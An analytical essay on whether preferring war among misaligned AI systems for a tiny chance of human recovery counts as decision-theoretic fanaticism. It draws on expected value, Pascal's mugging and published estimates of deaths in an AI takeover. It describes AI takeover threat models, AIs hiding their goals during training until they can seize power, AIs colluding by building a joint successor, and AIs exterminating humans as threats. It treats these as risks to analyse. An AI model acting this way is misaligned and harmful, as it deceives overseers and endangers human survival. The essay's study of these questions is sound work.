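# Is it fanatical to prefer war among AI systems for a slim chance of human recovery?

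## The choice between AI conflict and a unified AI order

The choice between AI conflict and a unified AI order arises if AI systems have taken power from humanity and pursue goals that nobody intended. The systems might settle into a single stable order, under which most people would probably live on without any say over the future. Or they might fight one another, which could kill everyone but might also give people a slim chance of regaining control. If a future under human control would be valuable enough, the standard way of weighing risks ranks the war above the peace, however slim that chance is. Many philosophers call such a preference fanatical, meaning that it lets an arbitrarily small probability outweigh any sure good if the possible gain is large enough. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) addresses the general question of how much anyone should sacrifice for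 a tiny probability of an astronomically large gain. In this case, the sacrifice would be accepting a higher risk of human extinction.

### Two futures and three outcomes

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) both stress that a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

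*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual reason why an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests would seek power. The system can achieve more of its goals in a world it controls, and people who try to control it stand in the way. It could behave well during training and for some time afterwards, and act on its real goals only once it had the means. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through trades with people that the AIs largely honour. People disagree about how likely a takeover is, but the choice discussed here takes one as given.

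A unified order is a stable arrangement in which one misaligned AI or several cooperating ones hold effectively all power. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, notes that a sole ruler determines human destiny even when it leaves some of its powers unused. AI conflict is sustained war or destructive rivalry among misaligned AI systems, none of which controls everything. Ten AIs that keep a treaty form a unified order, so the number of systems does not distinguish the two. The number also does not determine whether people have a place in the result. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), counts a world of many comparable misaligned systems, competing and coordinating in complicated ways, as a catastrophe if it leaves humans out.

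People who have already lost power can hardly choose between these futures, but people who still hold it might change the odds. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models a race between two power-seeking systems. The first prepares an attack on every potential rival, and the second starts preparing a defence some time later. The first ends up alone if its attack takes less time to prepare than the second system's delay and defence combined. With an average delay of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, this outcome is almost certain. With a delay of 15 and an attack time of 30, its chance drops to about 0.3%. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that anything that shortens the leader's head start or slows its attack makes several surviving systems more likely. The model does not cover whether the survivors then fight or make terms.

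In either future, humans could go extinct, survive without control over their long-term future (disempowered survival), or survive and regain that control (human recovery). Disempowered survival covers a wide range of outcomes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes a takeover in which humanity loses control over its future from one that also deprives people of the capacity to lead flourishing lives, and both belong in this category. It also includes Redwood's scenario, in which people are kept alive in a shelter after industry has destroyed the biosphere, and Wu's worst case, in which AIs use humans as slaves.

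The reason to prefer war is that rival AIs may get in each other's way, while a single AI ruler could carry out its plans unopposed and, if those plans excluded human control, might never lose power. In Wu's account, an AI may deal with its strong rivals before it turns to people, and it may block another AI's attempt to exterminate them if their death would help that rival more than itself. Meanwhile, people could recover and build up strength in secret. The reason to reject this gamble is that the war may kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which states hand their borders to drone fleets with hard-coded red lines, each automated reply crosses a deeper line, and the machines fight on while the populations behind them die. That war begins between states rather than misaligned AIs, but escalation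 that no one can stop is, if anything, easier to imagine between misaligned AIs.

Rivalry also removes a protection that a unified order could offer. Redwood estimates that keeping humans alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually command, so a sole ruler with even a faint motive to spare people could do so while giving up almost nothing. But if AIs were in an industrial race and could not coordinate, a system that slowed down to spare people might lose a good part of what it was racing for. Having more rogue systems also makes it more likely that one of them would gain from mass death, for instance through a pandemic.

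Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nonetheless judge a world of many AIs safer on balance, but their reasons lend little support to war. Their main argument supposes that one AI in ten shares human values, so a single ruler has a 10% chance of being friendly, while a large population of AIs would almost surely include some friendly ones. That argument doesn't apply here, because every AI in the present choice is misaligned. Their remark that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and that humanity might do the same, still applies. They also warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" of fighting among AIs, and they allow that enough persistent conflict could reverse their verdict. Wu's rivals are each too strong for the others to destroy, and the arrangement lasts for a good while, which sounds more like a stand-off than a war. Both works make a case for divided power,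 but the case for open conflict is weaker and has to rest on the value of what people might win back.

### Expected value

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a raffle sells 500 tickets at £2 each and has a single prize of £600, a ticket has an expected value of £1.20, so a buyer who cares only about money should keep the £2. If the prize were £1,500, the expected value would be £3, even though the chance of winning would still be 1 in 500. With that larger prize, a ticket's expected value would equal its price if the chance of winning were 1 in 750.

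Ranking options by expected value is the standard view in the theory of rational choice. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) sets out two standard arguments for it, one of which appeals to the long run. As a series of independent gambles grows, someone who always takes the option with the higher expected value becomes ever more likely to finish ahead of someone who follows another rule. This is a good reason for an insurer, who takes many gambles, but it has much less force for a single war that would settle the fate of humanity.

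The other argument does not rely on repetition. If a person's preferences among risky prospects obey certain axioms, there is a way to assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected number. But those numbers are derived from the preferences, so they need not match an independent count of how much good an outcome contains, such as the number of lives in it. The example below uses an independent count of this kind.

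### The running example

Give extinction the value 0, disempowered survival the value 1, and human recovery the value V, which is larger than 1. For each of the two futures, let e be the chance of extinction and r the chance of recovery. The remaining probability, 1 − e − r, belongs to disempowered survival. The expected value of a future is then

e × 0 + (1 − e − r) × 1 + r × V = 1 − e + r × (V − 1).

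In words: begin with 1, the value of certain survival without control, take away the chance of extinction, and add the chance of recovery multiplied by the extra value that recovery brings. Now subtract the expected value of the unified order from that of conflict. The 1s cancel, and conflict has the higher expected value exactly when

(difference in r) × (V − 1) > difference in e,

where each difference is the figure for conflict minus the figure for the unified order. The left side is what the war adds through recovery and the right side is what it costs in extinction risk. The absolute level of danger has dropped out. If the chance of extinction were ten percentage points higher in both futures, the comparison would come out the same.

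The probabilities here are stipulations. The unified order has e = 0.25 and r = 0, which gives it an expected value of 0.75, and conflict has e = 0.50. The 0.25 comes from a rough guess by Redwood Research about AI takeover in general, which does not separate unified orders from conflicts. The 0.50 doubles that figure to represent a war much more dangerous than the peace. Setting r at exactly zero for the unified order is also a simplification, since even a stable order might one day break down.

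To put a number on V as well, let one unit of value be 10¹⁷ human lives. That is 10 billion lives a century for a billion years, or roughly how many people would live if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted about that long. The figure is generous for disempowered survival, because it values a life without control over the future as highly as a free one and assumes that the rulers tolerate people for a billion years. It also assumes that such lives are worth living. If they resembled Wu's slavery, survival might be worse than extinction, and the scale would have to change.

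For recovery, the example uses a much larger estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Tarsney cites, that a civilisation originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. This assumes that humanity settles a large part of the accessible universe and that most of its members live in digital form. Dividing 10⁵² by 10¹⁷ gives V = 10³⁵.

The last number to set in the example is the chance of recovery under conflict, which differs across three versions. In the first it is 1 in 20, an ordinary long shot. In the second it is 1 in 10,000, and in the third it is 10⁻³⁰, which Tarsney uses to stand for an arbitrarily small probability.

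| Chance of recovery under conflict | Expected value of conflict | Expected value of the unified order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 5 × 10³³ | 0.75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10³¹ | 0.75 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | about 100,000 | 0.75 |

Conflict has the higher expected value in all three versions, by a wide margin. The break-even chance is the added chance of recovery at which the two futures have equal expected value. Here it is 0.25 divided by V − 1, or about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁶. Even in the third version, the added chance of recovery is 400,000 times the break-even chance.

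Suppose that a billion billion civilisations faced the choice in the third version and all chose war. About a quarter of a billion billion more of them would die out than if they had all chosen the unified order, and the chance that even one would recover is about one in a trillion. The expected value of war would still be more than 100,000 times that of the unified order, but practically all of it would come from an outcome that would almost certainly never occur in any of them.

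Lower estimates of V change the result only in the version where the chance of recovery is 10⁻³⁰. In the argument Tarsney quotes from Bostrom, the 10⁵² estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct. That lowers V to about 10³³ and raises the break-even chance to about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁴, so conflict still has the higher expected value in all three versions. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number of future lives on the order of 10³⁰, or 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about the more expansive scenarios. If recovery were worth 10³⁰ lives, V would be 10¹³ and the break-even chance about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Conflict would still have a much higher expected value if the chance of recovery were 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000, but a lower one if it were 10⁻³⁰.

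The two estimates are further apart than they look, because an average of 10³⁰ lives implies a probability of at most about 10⁻²² for a future of 10⁵² lives, whereas the hedged version of Bostrom's argument gives it 1%. The third version therefore depends on a tiny probability of recovery and on how seriously one takes the largest estimates of what recovery would bring, while the first two depend on neither.

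## What makes a preference fanatical

In decision theory, fanaticism is a thesis about how much weight a small probability can have, not a description of someone's temperament. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, traces the term to work by Nick Bostrom in 2011 and Nicholas Beckstead in 2013, though Beckstead called the closest version "recklessness". Judging whether a preference for AI conflict is fanatical requires the exact definition, kept separate from several puzzles that also involve small chances of large prizes.

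### The thesis and its opposite

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the thesis that, for any good outcome, any worse outcome and any probability p above zero, there is a third outcome so good that rationality requires a person to prefer a chance p of it, with the worse outcome otherwise, to the good outcome for sure. The third outcome can be as good as p requires, so the thesis does not commit anyone to a long shot at a particular prize, such as a future of 10⁵² lives.

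In the running example, the good outcome is certain disempowered survival and the worse one is extinction. Fanaticism then implies that for any chance of recovery above zero, even one in a trillion, some recovered future would be good enough to justify accepting almost certain extinction.

Tarsney illustrates how hard fanaticism is to accept with a gamble on all sentient life on Earth. One option guarantees hundreds of millions of years in which large populations enjoy prosperity, justice and happiness. The other gives a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future and otherwise annihilates everyone at once. Fanaticism requires people to take the gamble if the better future is good enough, but Tarsney expects most of us to prefer the sure thing however good that future would be.

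The thesis also has a negative half, which concerns risks. For any good outcome, any worse outcome and any probability p, there is some outcome so terrible that a rational person would choose the worse outcome for certain over the good one with a risk p of the terrible one. A government that reasoned this way would accept the certain loss of a city to avoid a one-in-a-googol risk of a greater disaster, provided the disaster was bad enough. This tends to look less strange than the positive half, perhaps because it resembles buying insurance. A person could accept one half and reject the other. The case for AI conflict uses the positive half, since it relies on a tiny probability of a good outcome, human recovery.

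Anti-fanaticism is the opposite requirement. For some good outcome, some worse outcome and some small probability, a rational person must prefer the sure good to a gamble with that probability of a prize, however great, and the worse outcome otherwise. A rational person must also sometimes run a tiny enough risk of a disaster, however terrible, rather than accept a certain loss. Someone can reject fanaticism without accepting anti-fanaticism, because rationality might impose neither requirement. Tarsney defends a version of this middle view, called permissivism, in the 2026 Cambridge study *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*.

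Wilkinson's definition assigns numerical values to outcomes. It defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any finite value v and any tiny probability, there is a finite value V such that a chance of V at that probability, with 0 otherwise, is better than v for sure. Zero is only a point on the scale, so a world worth 0 could contain many happy lives. Only the sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter. Wilkinson's claim is about which option is better, while Tarsney's is about what rationality requires a person to prefer, but applying either one leads to much the same judgments about choices.

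Both definitions compare a gamble with a certainty, which real choices rarely offer. Tarsney gives an example in which no single probability is small. Suppose a person already has a chance of just under one half of winning a prize worth a million, and can either add 1 to every outcome or raise the chance of the prize by two in a million. The first option increases expected value by 1 and the second by 2. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds the simple gamble fanatical will react the same way to raising the chance here. Voting and efforts to prevent human extinction both have this structure.

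The same holds for the AI case, where the number to examine is always the added chance of recovery. The running example sets the chance of recovery under the unified order at zero, so the whole chance under conflict is added. If that order instead left people a 10% chance and war raised it by 10⁻³⁰, the total chance would not be tiny, but people would still face the extra risk of extinction for an increase of only 10⁻³⁰.

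### Why expected value leads to fanaticism and expected utility need not

Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value and thinks outcomes can be good without limit has to accept fanaticism. Suppose the worse outcome is worth 0 and the sure good is worth v. A chance p of a prize worth V has an expected value of p × V, which exceeds v when V is larger than v divided by p. If v is 1 and p is one in a googol, the prize must be worth more than 10¹⁰⁰. If value has no upper limit, a large enough prize is possible for any p above 0.

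Whether value has a ceiling is a question about ethics rather than risk. Wilkinson concentrates on totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it, so that more good lives always add more value. But he thinks the problem extends well beyond totalism. Even if one cares about average rather than total value, a population consisting of a single blissful life can have an average as high as one likes if that life is long enough.

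Expected utility differs from expected value because it uses utilities, which are numbers derived from a person's preferences. These can be on any scale as long as better outcomes get higher numbers. One person's utility might be the square root of the number of lives saved. Saving 100 lives for sure then has a utility of 10, and a 50% chance of saving 300 has an expected utility of about 8.7, so this person saves the 100 even though the gamble would save 150 on average.

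Caution of this kind does not prevent fanaticism. Someone who counts every life equally would give up saving 100 lives for sure for a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving more than 100,000. The person with the square-root scale would need a chance of saving more than 100 million, but for any probability above zero, some number of lives would still be enough. A ceiling on the scale changes this. If extinction has a utility of 0, disempowered survival has 1 and nothing can have more than 2, then no recovered future, however good, justifies giving up certain survival for a chance below 1 in 2. As Wilkinson notes, expected utility theory can avoid fanatical verdicts in this way, though he argues that doing so creates other problems.

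### Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game

In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief requires a finite sacrifice and, if God exists, brings eternal happiness. If eternal happiness is infinitely valuable, any chance of it has infinite expected value, whether that chance is one in two or one in a googol. Under fanaticism the probability always matters, because a smaller probability requires a larger prize. When the value of recovery is fixed, as in the running example, conflict is the worse option once the added chance of recovery falls below the break-even chance.

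A secular choice can also involve an infinite prize. In a case that Wilkinson names Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, a donor with $2,000 can prevent one death from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. This research has a very small chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson points out that a large enough finite number of lives has the same effect, which is why his definition of fanaticism does not mention infinity.

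Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought Pascal's original argument was easy to answer because for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards something else, and the infinities can be said to cancel. Finite stakes are harder to cancel. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the simulation we supposedly live in to kill an unimaginably large but finite number of people.

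The difficulty comes from a common way of assigning probabilities that favors hypotheses with short descriptions. A very short description can name a very large number. In Yudkowsky's notation, the five characters 3^^^3 stand for a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes, and each further ^ makes the number vastly larger while hardly lengthening the threat. The stakes therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that, although a person would dismiss the threat, an AI that strictly followed such a rule would let threats like this dominate everything it did.

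In Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun makes a promise instead of a threat. He asks for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected return is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

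Pascal's mugging makes fanatical reasoning look foolish partly because of features that fanaticism does not involve. The mugger wants something, offers only his word as evidence, and sets the size of the prize after he has heard the odds. Early in the dialogue, Pascal gives the natural defence that larger promises are harder to believe. He allows perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay him tenfold, but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times as much.

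Pascal's defence against the mugger, giving less credence to larger promises, applies to estimates of what people could do if they regained control from AI systems. A claim that a recovered humanity would produce 10⁵² lives deserves less confidence than a claim that it would produce 10¹⁸. But nobody in this choice is offering a prize in return for a wallet, and the chance that people regain control does not fall when somebody raises the estimate.

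In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The payout doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible ending adds $1 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite, although every payout is finite and the chance of winning more than $1,000 is only 1 in 512. This puzzle requires infinitely many possible outcomes, unlike the choice about AI conflict, which has three outcomes and finite expected values. The two are still connected, because fanatical preferences make it possible to construct similar games with outcomes other than money, and the resulting paradoxes are a serious objection to fanaticism.

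### Muggers and moonshots

Many sensible projects will probably fail, and people do not usually think it irrational to attempt them. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek asks why a person may refuse a mugger but not a moonshot. He compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and she promises to release it in return for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people feel the same. But if the two offers have the same expected value, expected value theory ranks them equally.

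A rule that ignores all small probabilities does no better, because it would dismiss an unlikely snowfall along with a magic spell. Kaczmarek first suggests that a rational person may instead ignore possibilities that are far enough from their best understanding of how things are. His solution relies on the fact that something can be very unlikely without being strange. A fair coin landing heads ten times in a row would fit our picture of the world, but a working spell would overturn it.

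This suggestion fails when someone is unsure which of several such theories is right. Kaczmarek imagines three possible events and three theories. Two of the theories each have a 49% chance of being right, and the third has a 2% chance. Each event fits a different theory well and the other two badly. With suitable distances, averaging over the theories puts the two events that the likelier theories support just past the cut-off, while the event that only the 2% theory supports stays inside it. The person could then ignore both likely events and stake everything on the unlikely one.

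Kaczmarek's revised principle takes probability into account again. A possibility is outlandish if it occurs only on theories that a person scarcely believes, even taken together. A rational person may ignore outlandish possibilities but doesn't have to, and Kaczmarek leans towards letting people gamble on magic. Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but it happens on theories that everyone accepts, so a rational person has to weigh the warlord's offer by its expected value. Kaczmarek concedes that she might be lying too, but under his principle a swindler can't make up for an absurd story by promising more.

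On this account, a person could be fully fanatical about moonshots and still refuse to pay muggers, so an argument that succeeds against muggings might not refute fanaticism.

Human recovery during a war between AI systems seems compatible with our understanding of physics and history, since the rivals could weaken one another while some people survived out of their reach. But the size of the chance doesn't settle whether it can be ignored. Someone might arrive at 10⁻³⁰, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, by multiplying the chances of getting past many ordinary obstacles. They might also arrive at it because they think recovery is impossible unless our basic understanding of the world is wrong, and then Kaczmarek's principle would let them ignore it.

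### Which versions of the running example are fanatical

The running example sets the value of recovery at 10³⁵, but preferring conflict does not always require a value that large. With an extra extinction risk of 0.25, we can calculate how valuable recovery must be for the two futures to have equal expected value. As before, certain disempowered survival is worth 1 unit, which represents 10¹⁷ lives.

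| Chance of recovery under conflict | Value of recovery at which the futures tie | The same value in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 6 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | about 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁴⁶ |

If the chance of recovery is 1 in 20, preferring conflict is a risky bet. It means accepting 25 extra percentage points of extinction risk for a 5% chance of recovery, and it has the higher expected value for anyone who thinks a free future is more than six times as good as survival under AI rule. Cautious people will refuse it, as they might refuse an operation with similar odds, and arguing with them doesn't require a theory about tiny probabilities.

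At a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the bet makes sense only if recovery is worth at least 2.5 × 10⁴⁶ lives, and only estimates like Bostrom's go that high. Almost any decision-maker who is not moved by the sheer size of that number will prefer the unified order. Taking the bet at these odds fits the charge of fanaticism about as well as any single choice can.

People disagree about whether the preference is fanatical when the chance is 1 in 10,000. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million, so chances at least that large should raise no worry about Pascal's mugging. Its main example is aviation safety. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and the author suspects most people admire pilots who practise for it anyway. By this standard, a chance of 1 in 10,000 is easily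 large enough to avoid the worry.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so they can expect a one-in-a-million event to happen, whereas the war would happen once. Pilots also give up only some hours of training to prepare for such an event, while the war adds a one-in-four chance that everyone dies. The post makes a good case that chances of this size deserve some weight, but it leaves open how much a person should sacrifice for them.

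The value of recovery also depends on what recovered people go on to create, which is uncertain. For conflict to be the better choice at a 1 in 10,000 chance of recovery, a recovered humanity has to produce about 2,500 times as many lives as disempowered survival would contain, or free lives have to be far better than lives under AI rule. If recovered people have only a 1% chance of creating a future that large, the combined chance falls to one in a million, and the future has to be about a hundred times larger to compensate.

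Intuition is not much help with probabilities this small. Wilkinson cites experiments in which jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in 1,000,000, and others in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people barely distinguish between such probabilities, their sense of whether 1 in 10,000 is too small to act on deserves little weight.

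Two people may also prefer conflict at 1 in 20 for different reasons. One thinks freedom from AI rule is worth well over six times as much as survival without it. She would change her mind if the chance fell to one in a million, however large the future might be. Only the other reasons fanatically, because he thinks a large enough future can make up for any loss of probability. Even at one in a googol, he would prefer conflict if recovery were worth about 2.5 × 10⁹⁹.

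The charge of fanaticism therefore applies to a particular reason for preferring war, which is that war would be preferable however small the chance of human recovery, given a large enough prize. A single preference is at most evidence of that reason. Even someone who prefers war at a chance of 10⁻³⁰ could have utilities with an extremely high upper bound, and would then refuse at some smaller chance, however large the prize.

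### Ordinary risks of extinction and the hope of recovery

Some critics dismiss concern about AI as a Pascal's wager that multiplies an enormous catastrophe by a negligible chance. A common reply is that the people who are concerned don't think the chance is negligible. Pascal's mugging requires very small probabilities, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* warns against applying the term to high stakes alone. An estimated 10% or 25% chance of extinction is in the range of probabilities that patients and insurers routinely deal with.

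The reply is sound, but it only addresses how likely the danger is. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that we should look instead at the chance that our actions make a difference. Suppose that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley claims that he can make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging, because the chance that your wallet makes any difference is tiny. Thornley thinks that people who work on AI safety have a large enough chance of making a difference, since most of them are only a few acquaintances away from the politicians and company heads who make the decisions.

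In the choice about AI conflict, Thornley's point implies that the argument from ordinary probabilities does not carry over from extinction to recovery. That extinction is quite likely is no reason to think people could win back control from the systems that defeated them, and if anything it suggests they could not, so the hope of recovery needs evidence of its own. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a Secular Solstice speech, makes a similar point about efforts to avert catastrophe. If the odds of a good outcome are tiny enough, appeals to how bright the future could be become Pascalian too, like the beggar's offer of a utopia. In the running example, only the risks of extinction have ordinary probabilities in every version, and they favour the unified order.

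Under Thornley's test, anyone who hopes to influence which future comes about also has to count the chance that their effort makes a difference. Someone who could raise the probability of conflict over a unified order by one in a million would add only 5 in 100 million to the chance of recovery, even in the version where conflict gives a 1 in 20 chance. The added risk of extinction shrinks by the same factor, so this does not change which future has the higher expected value. But compared with a more certain way of doing good, the effort is a much longer shot than the war itself.

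## How small is the chance of human recovery?

The running example assumes that AI conflict raises the risk of extinction by 25 percentage points and raises the chance of human recovery by some amount. Both assumptions are about what misaligned AIs would do, and the evidence for them is uneven. Several people have published guesses about how many would die if AIs took power, and some have argued about whether rivalry among the AIs would help. There are arguments about the chance of humans regaining control, but hardly any numerical estimates.

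### Does conflict make extinction more likely?

Wu thinks that AIs which obstruct and distract one another make extinction "far less likely". If this is right, conflict has the higher expected value even if it adds nothing to the chance of recovery, so a person could prefer it without relying on a small probability.

However, Wu is describing a stand-off. Once the rivals are fighting, the same motives can work against people. An AI that protects humans because their deaths would help an opponent might kill them if the opponent depended on their labour. Wu offers no probabilities, but expects that AIs may treat any attempt to restore human civilisation as a threat to their goals, which weakens the hope that people could quietly rebuild.

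Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives an economic argument for the same side. He considers an AI that cares nothing for human welfare but wants things that people produce. If people can move to a rival's territory, the AI takes less, because taking everything would drive away the producers it depends on. A patient AI would leave people enough to stay productive even if it had no rivals. Thompson thinks the worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the AI, that they have nowhere to flee, and that the AI cares little about the future.

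War could bring about the last two of these conditions. People can't easily cross a front line, and an AI that may not survive the year has little reason to protect next year's output. The argument also depends on human output being worth taking, which is doubtful once machines can do the same work more cheaply.

Exterminating humanity would be difficult even without a war among AIs. A researcher at the policy institute RAND, writing in Scientific American, argues that no AI could do it by accident. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of systems such as nuclear weapons or chemical plants, and get people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep itself running after society collapsed. Rivals could interfere with several of these steps, and a war that wrecked the AIs' factories might leave them dependent on human labour.

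Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on fatalities, disagrees about accidents. He thinks most of the danger comes from AIs that have already won and kill people as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. The two positions are compatible if the RAND researcher's obstacles apply to an AI that is still fighting for power and Greenblatt's danger begins after it has won.

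The running example takes its 25% risk of extinction under the unified order from Greenblatt's guess for takeovers in general. He also expects that, on average, about half of the people now alive would die. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes", but he explains his reasoning. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because others, such as aliens they might meet, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. Together, these estimates imply a nearly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs have a motive and that it is enough.

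He then allows a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which lowers the 20% to a 15% chance that industrial growth causes extinction. He also notes that some AIs may not want rapid growth. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and 5% for killing during the takeover, which makes roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so overall he expects half of people to die.

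Whether a slight motive to preserve people would be enough depends largely on the form it takes. An AI willing to use a billionth of its resources on people, however much it had, would keep them alive. But if it considered the absolute amount, it might refuse, because a billionth of everything it could reach amounts to a whole galaxy.

This calculation can include Greenblatt's two reasons for thinking that many AIs make things worse. An uncoordinated industrial race makes a slight motive less likely to suffice, and a larger number of rogue AIs raises the risk of killing during the takeover. Suppose that in a war slight motives failed 60% of the time instead of 15%, and the risk of killing during the takeover doubled. If the other relationships stayed the same, the parts would be as follows.

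| Cause of extinction | Guess for takeover in general | Illustration for AI conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | about 35% |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 4% |
| Killing during the struggle for power | 5% | 10% |
| Total | about 25% | about 50% |

The total in the right-hand column matches the running example's figure for conflict. Greenblatt gives no numbers for war, so the match only shows what someone would have to believe to accept the example, namely that the motives that usually protect people in a takeover would fail more often than not once the AIs were at war.

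The notes also contain a point in favour of war. Greenblatt expects rapid industrial growth if even some of the AIs want it, unless the others coordinate to prevent it or fight the ones that expand. A war that kept every AI from building at full speed would delay this growth, which he thinks is the process most likely to kill everyone.

Another of his remarks weakens what looks like the strongest part of the case for war. An AI without total dominance has more to fear from people, so it may kill most of them to protect its position. War gives people a chance to recover by dividing and weakening the AIs, but that also gives the AIs more reason to see people as a threat and exterminate them.

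The limits on war between states might not carry over to a war among AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein notes that enemies who want to restrain a war need points of similarity that each expects the other to respect, such as cities and civilians on both sides. He worries that a war between humans and AIs would lack these. A war among AIs might lack them too, because no combatant would have a population of its own to protect, so none could agree to spare the other's civilians in exchange for the safety of its own.

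In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives 63% to futures in which it kills under 1% of people and only 8% to those in which it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers both outright extinction and the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. These figures must include futures without a takeover, because he expects about 89% of people to die if there is one, so his 29% and Greenblatt's 25% don't estimate the same thing.

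Levin thinks that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that defences such as armies, hospitals and power grids tend to hold until they fail all at once. He compares the result to air crashes, in which it is uncommon for about half of the passengers to die. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate calmly, since current systems that defy people often seem to have lapsed into delusion or a malicious role.

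If Levin is right, Wu's survivors are unlikely to gather strength while the AIs are busy, because any population large enough to recover would also alarm the AIs. But the more likely extinction is under a takeover, the less a war can add to the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction under the unified order were 85% instead of 25%. A war that left a 5% chance of recovery could then raise the risk by at most 10 points. Recovery would need to be worth only three times as much as disempowered survival, instead of six, for war and the unified order to have equal expected value.

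It is reasonable to assume that open war would raise the risk of extinction, though the 25-point increase is a guess. It is much less clear that an armed stand-off would raise it at all.

### Would the AIs keep fighting?

People can benefit from a war among AIs only while it weakens the AIs, and the AIs may have good reasons to stop. In the bargaining model of war that Goldstein uses, fighting destroys resources that the parties could have divided, so both would usually prefer some settlement. Wars happen when the parties disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep a deal. AIs that improve quickly would have trouble trusting each other, because a system that accepts an even split may later face a much stronger rival.

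Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that advanced AIs could overcome such distrust. If they can read one another's code, they could build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mix of their own, check that it has those goals, and hand everything over to it. Very good reasoners might also converge on similar methods and so predict each other's choices without communicating. People couldn't join such a treaty because they don't know how to specify their own values precisely and couldn't verify the successor's goals.

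Ruthenis regards these mechanisms as plausible but unnecessary. The main point is that enemies who can negotiate quickly and often will shape a settlement to suit themselves, which Ruthenis illustrates with a story about colonisation. A member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other by offering to lead one of them into a trap. The powers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. But they meet constantly, understand each other's hints, and can each answer the tribe's offer with a better one that the tribe never hears about, and they end up agreeing to share the territory.

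A commenter on the post objects that some AIs' goals would be closer to human ones than others'. The closest might ally with people, as democracies allied in the Second World War, while the rest formed an opposing bloc. This is the best hope for outside help in the present case, since a misaligned AI can still be much less hostile to people than its rivals are. But at least one of the strong AIs would have to be this much less hostile.

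Ruthenis writes about AIs that humans are trying to supervise, but the argument applies equally to AIs that have already won. If it is correct, some of the wars that people might hope to exploit would never start, and others would end in a treaty. After such a treaty, people would live under a unified order anyway, having also suffered the war's casualties.

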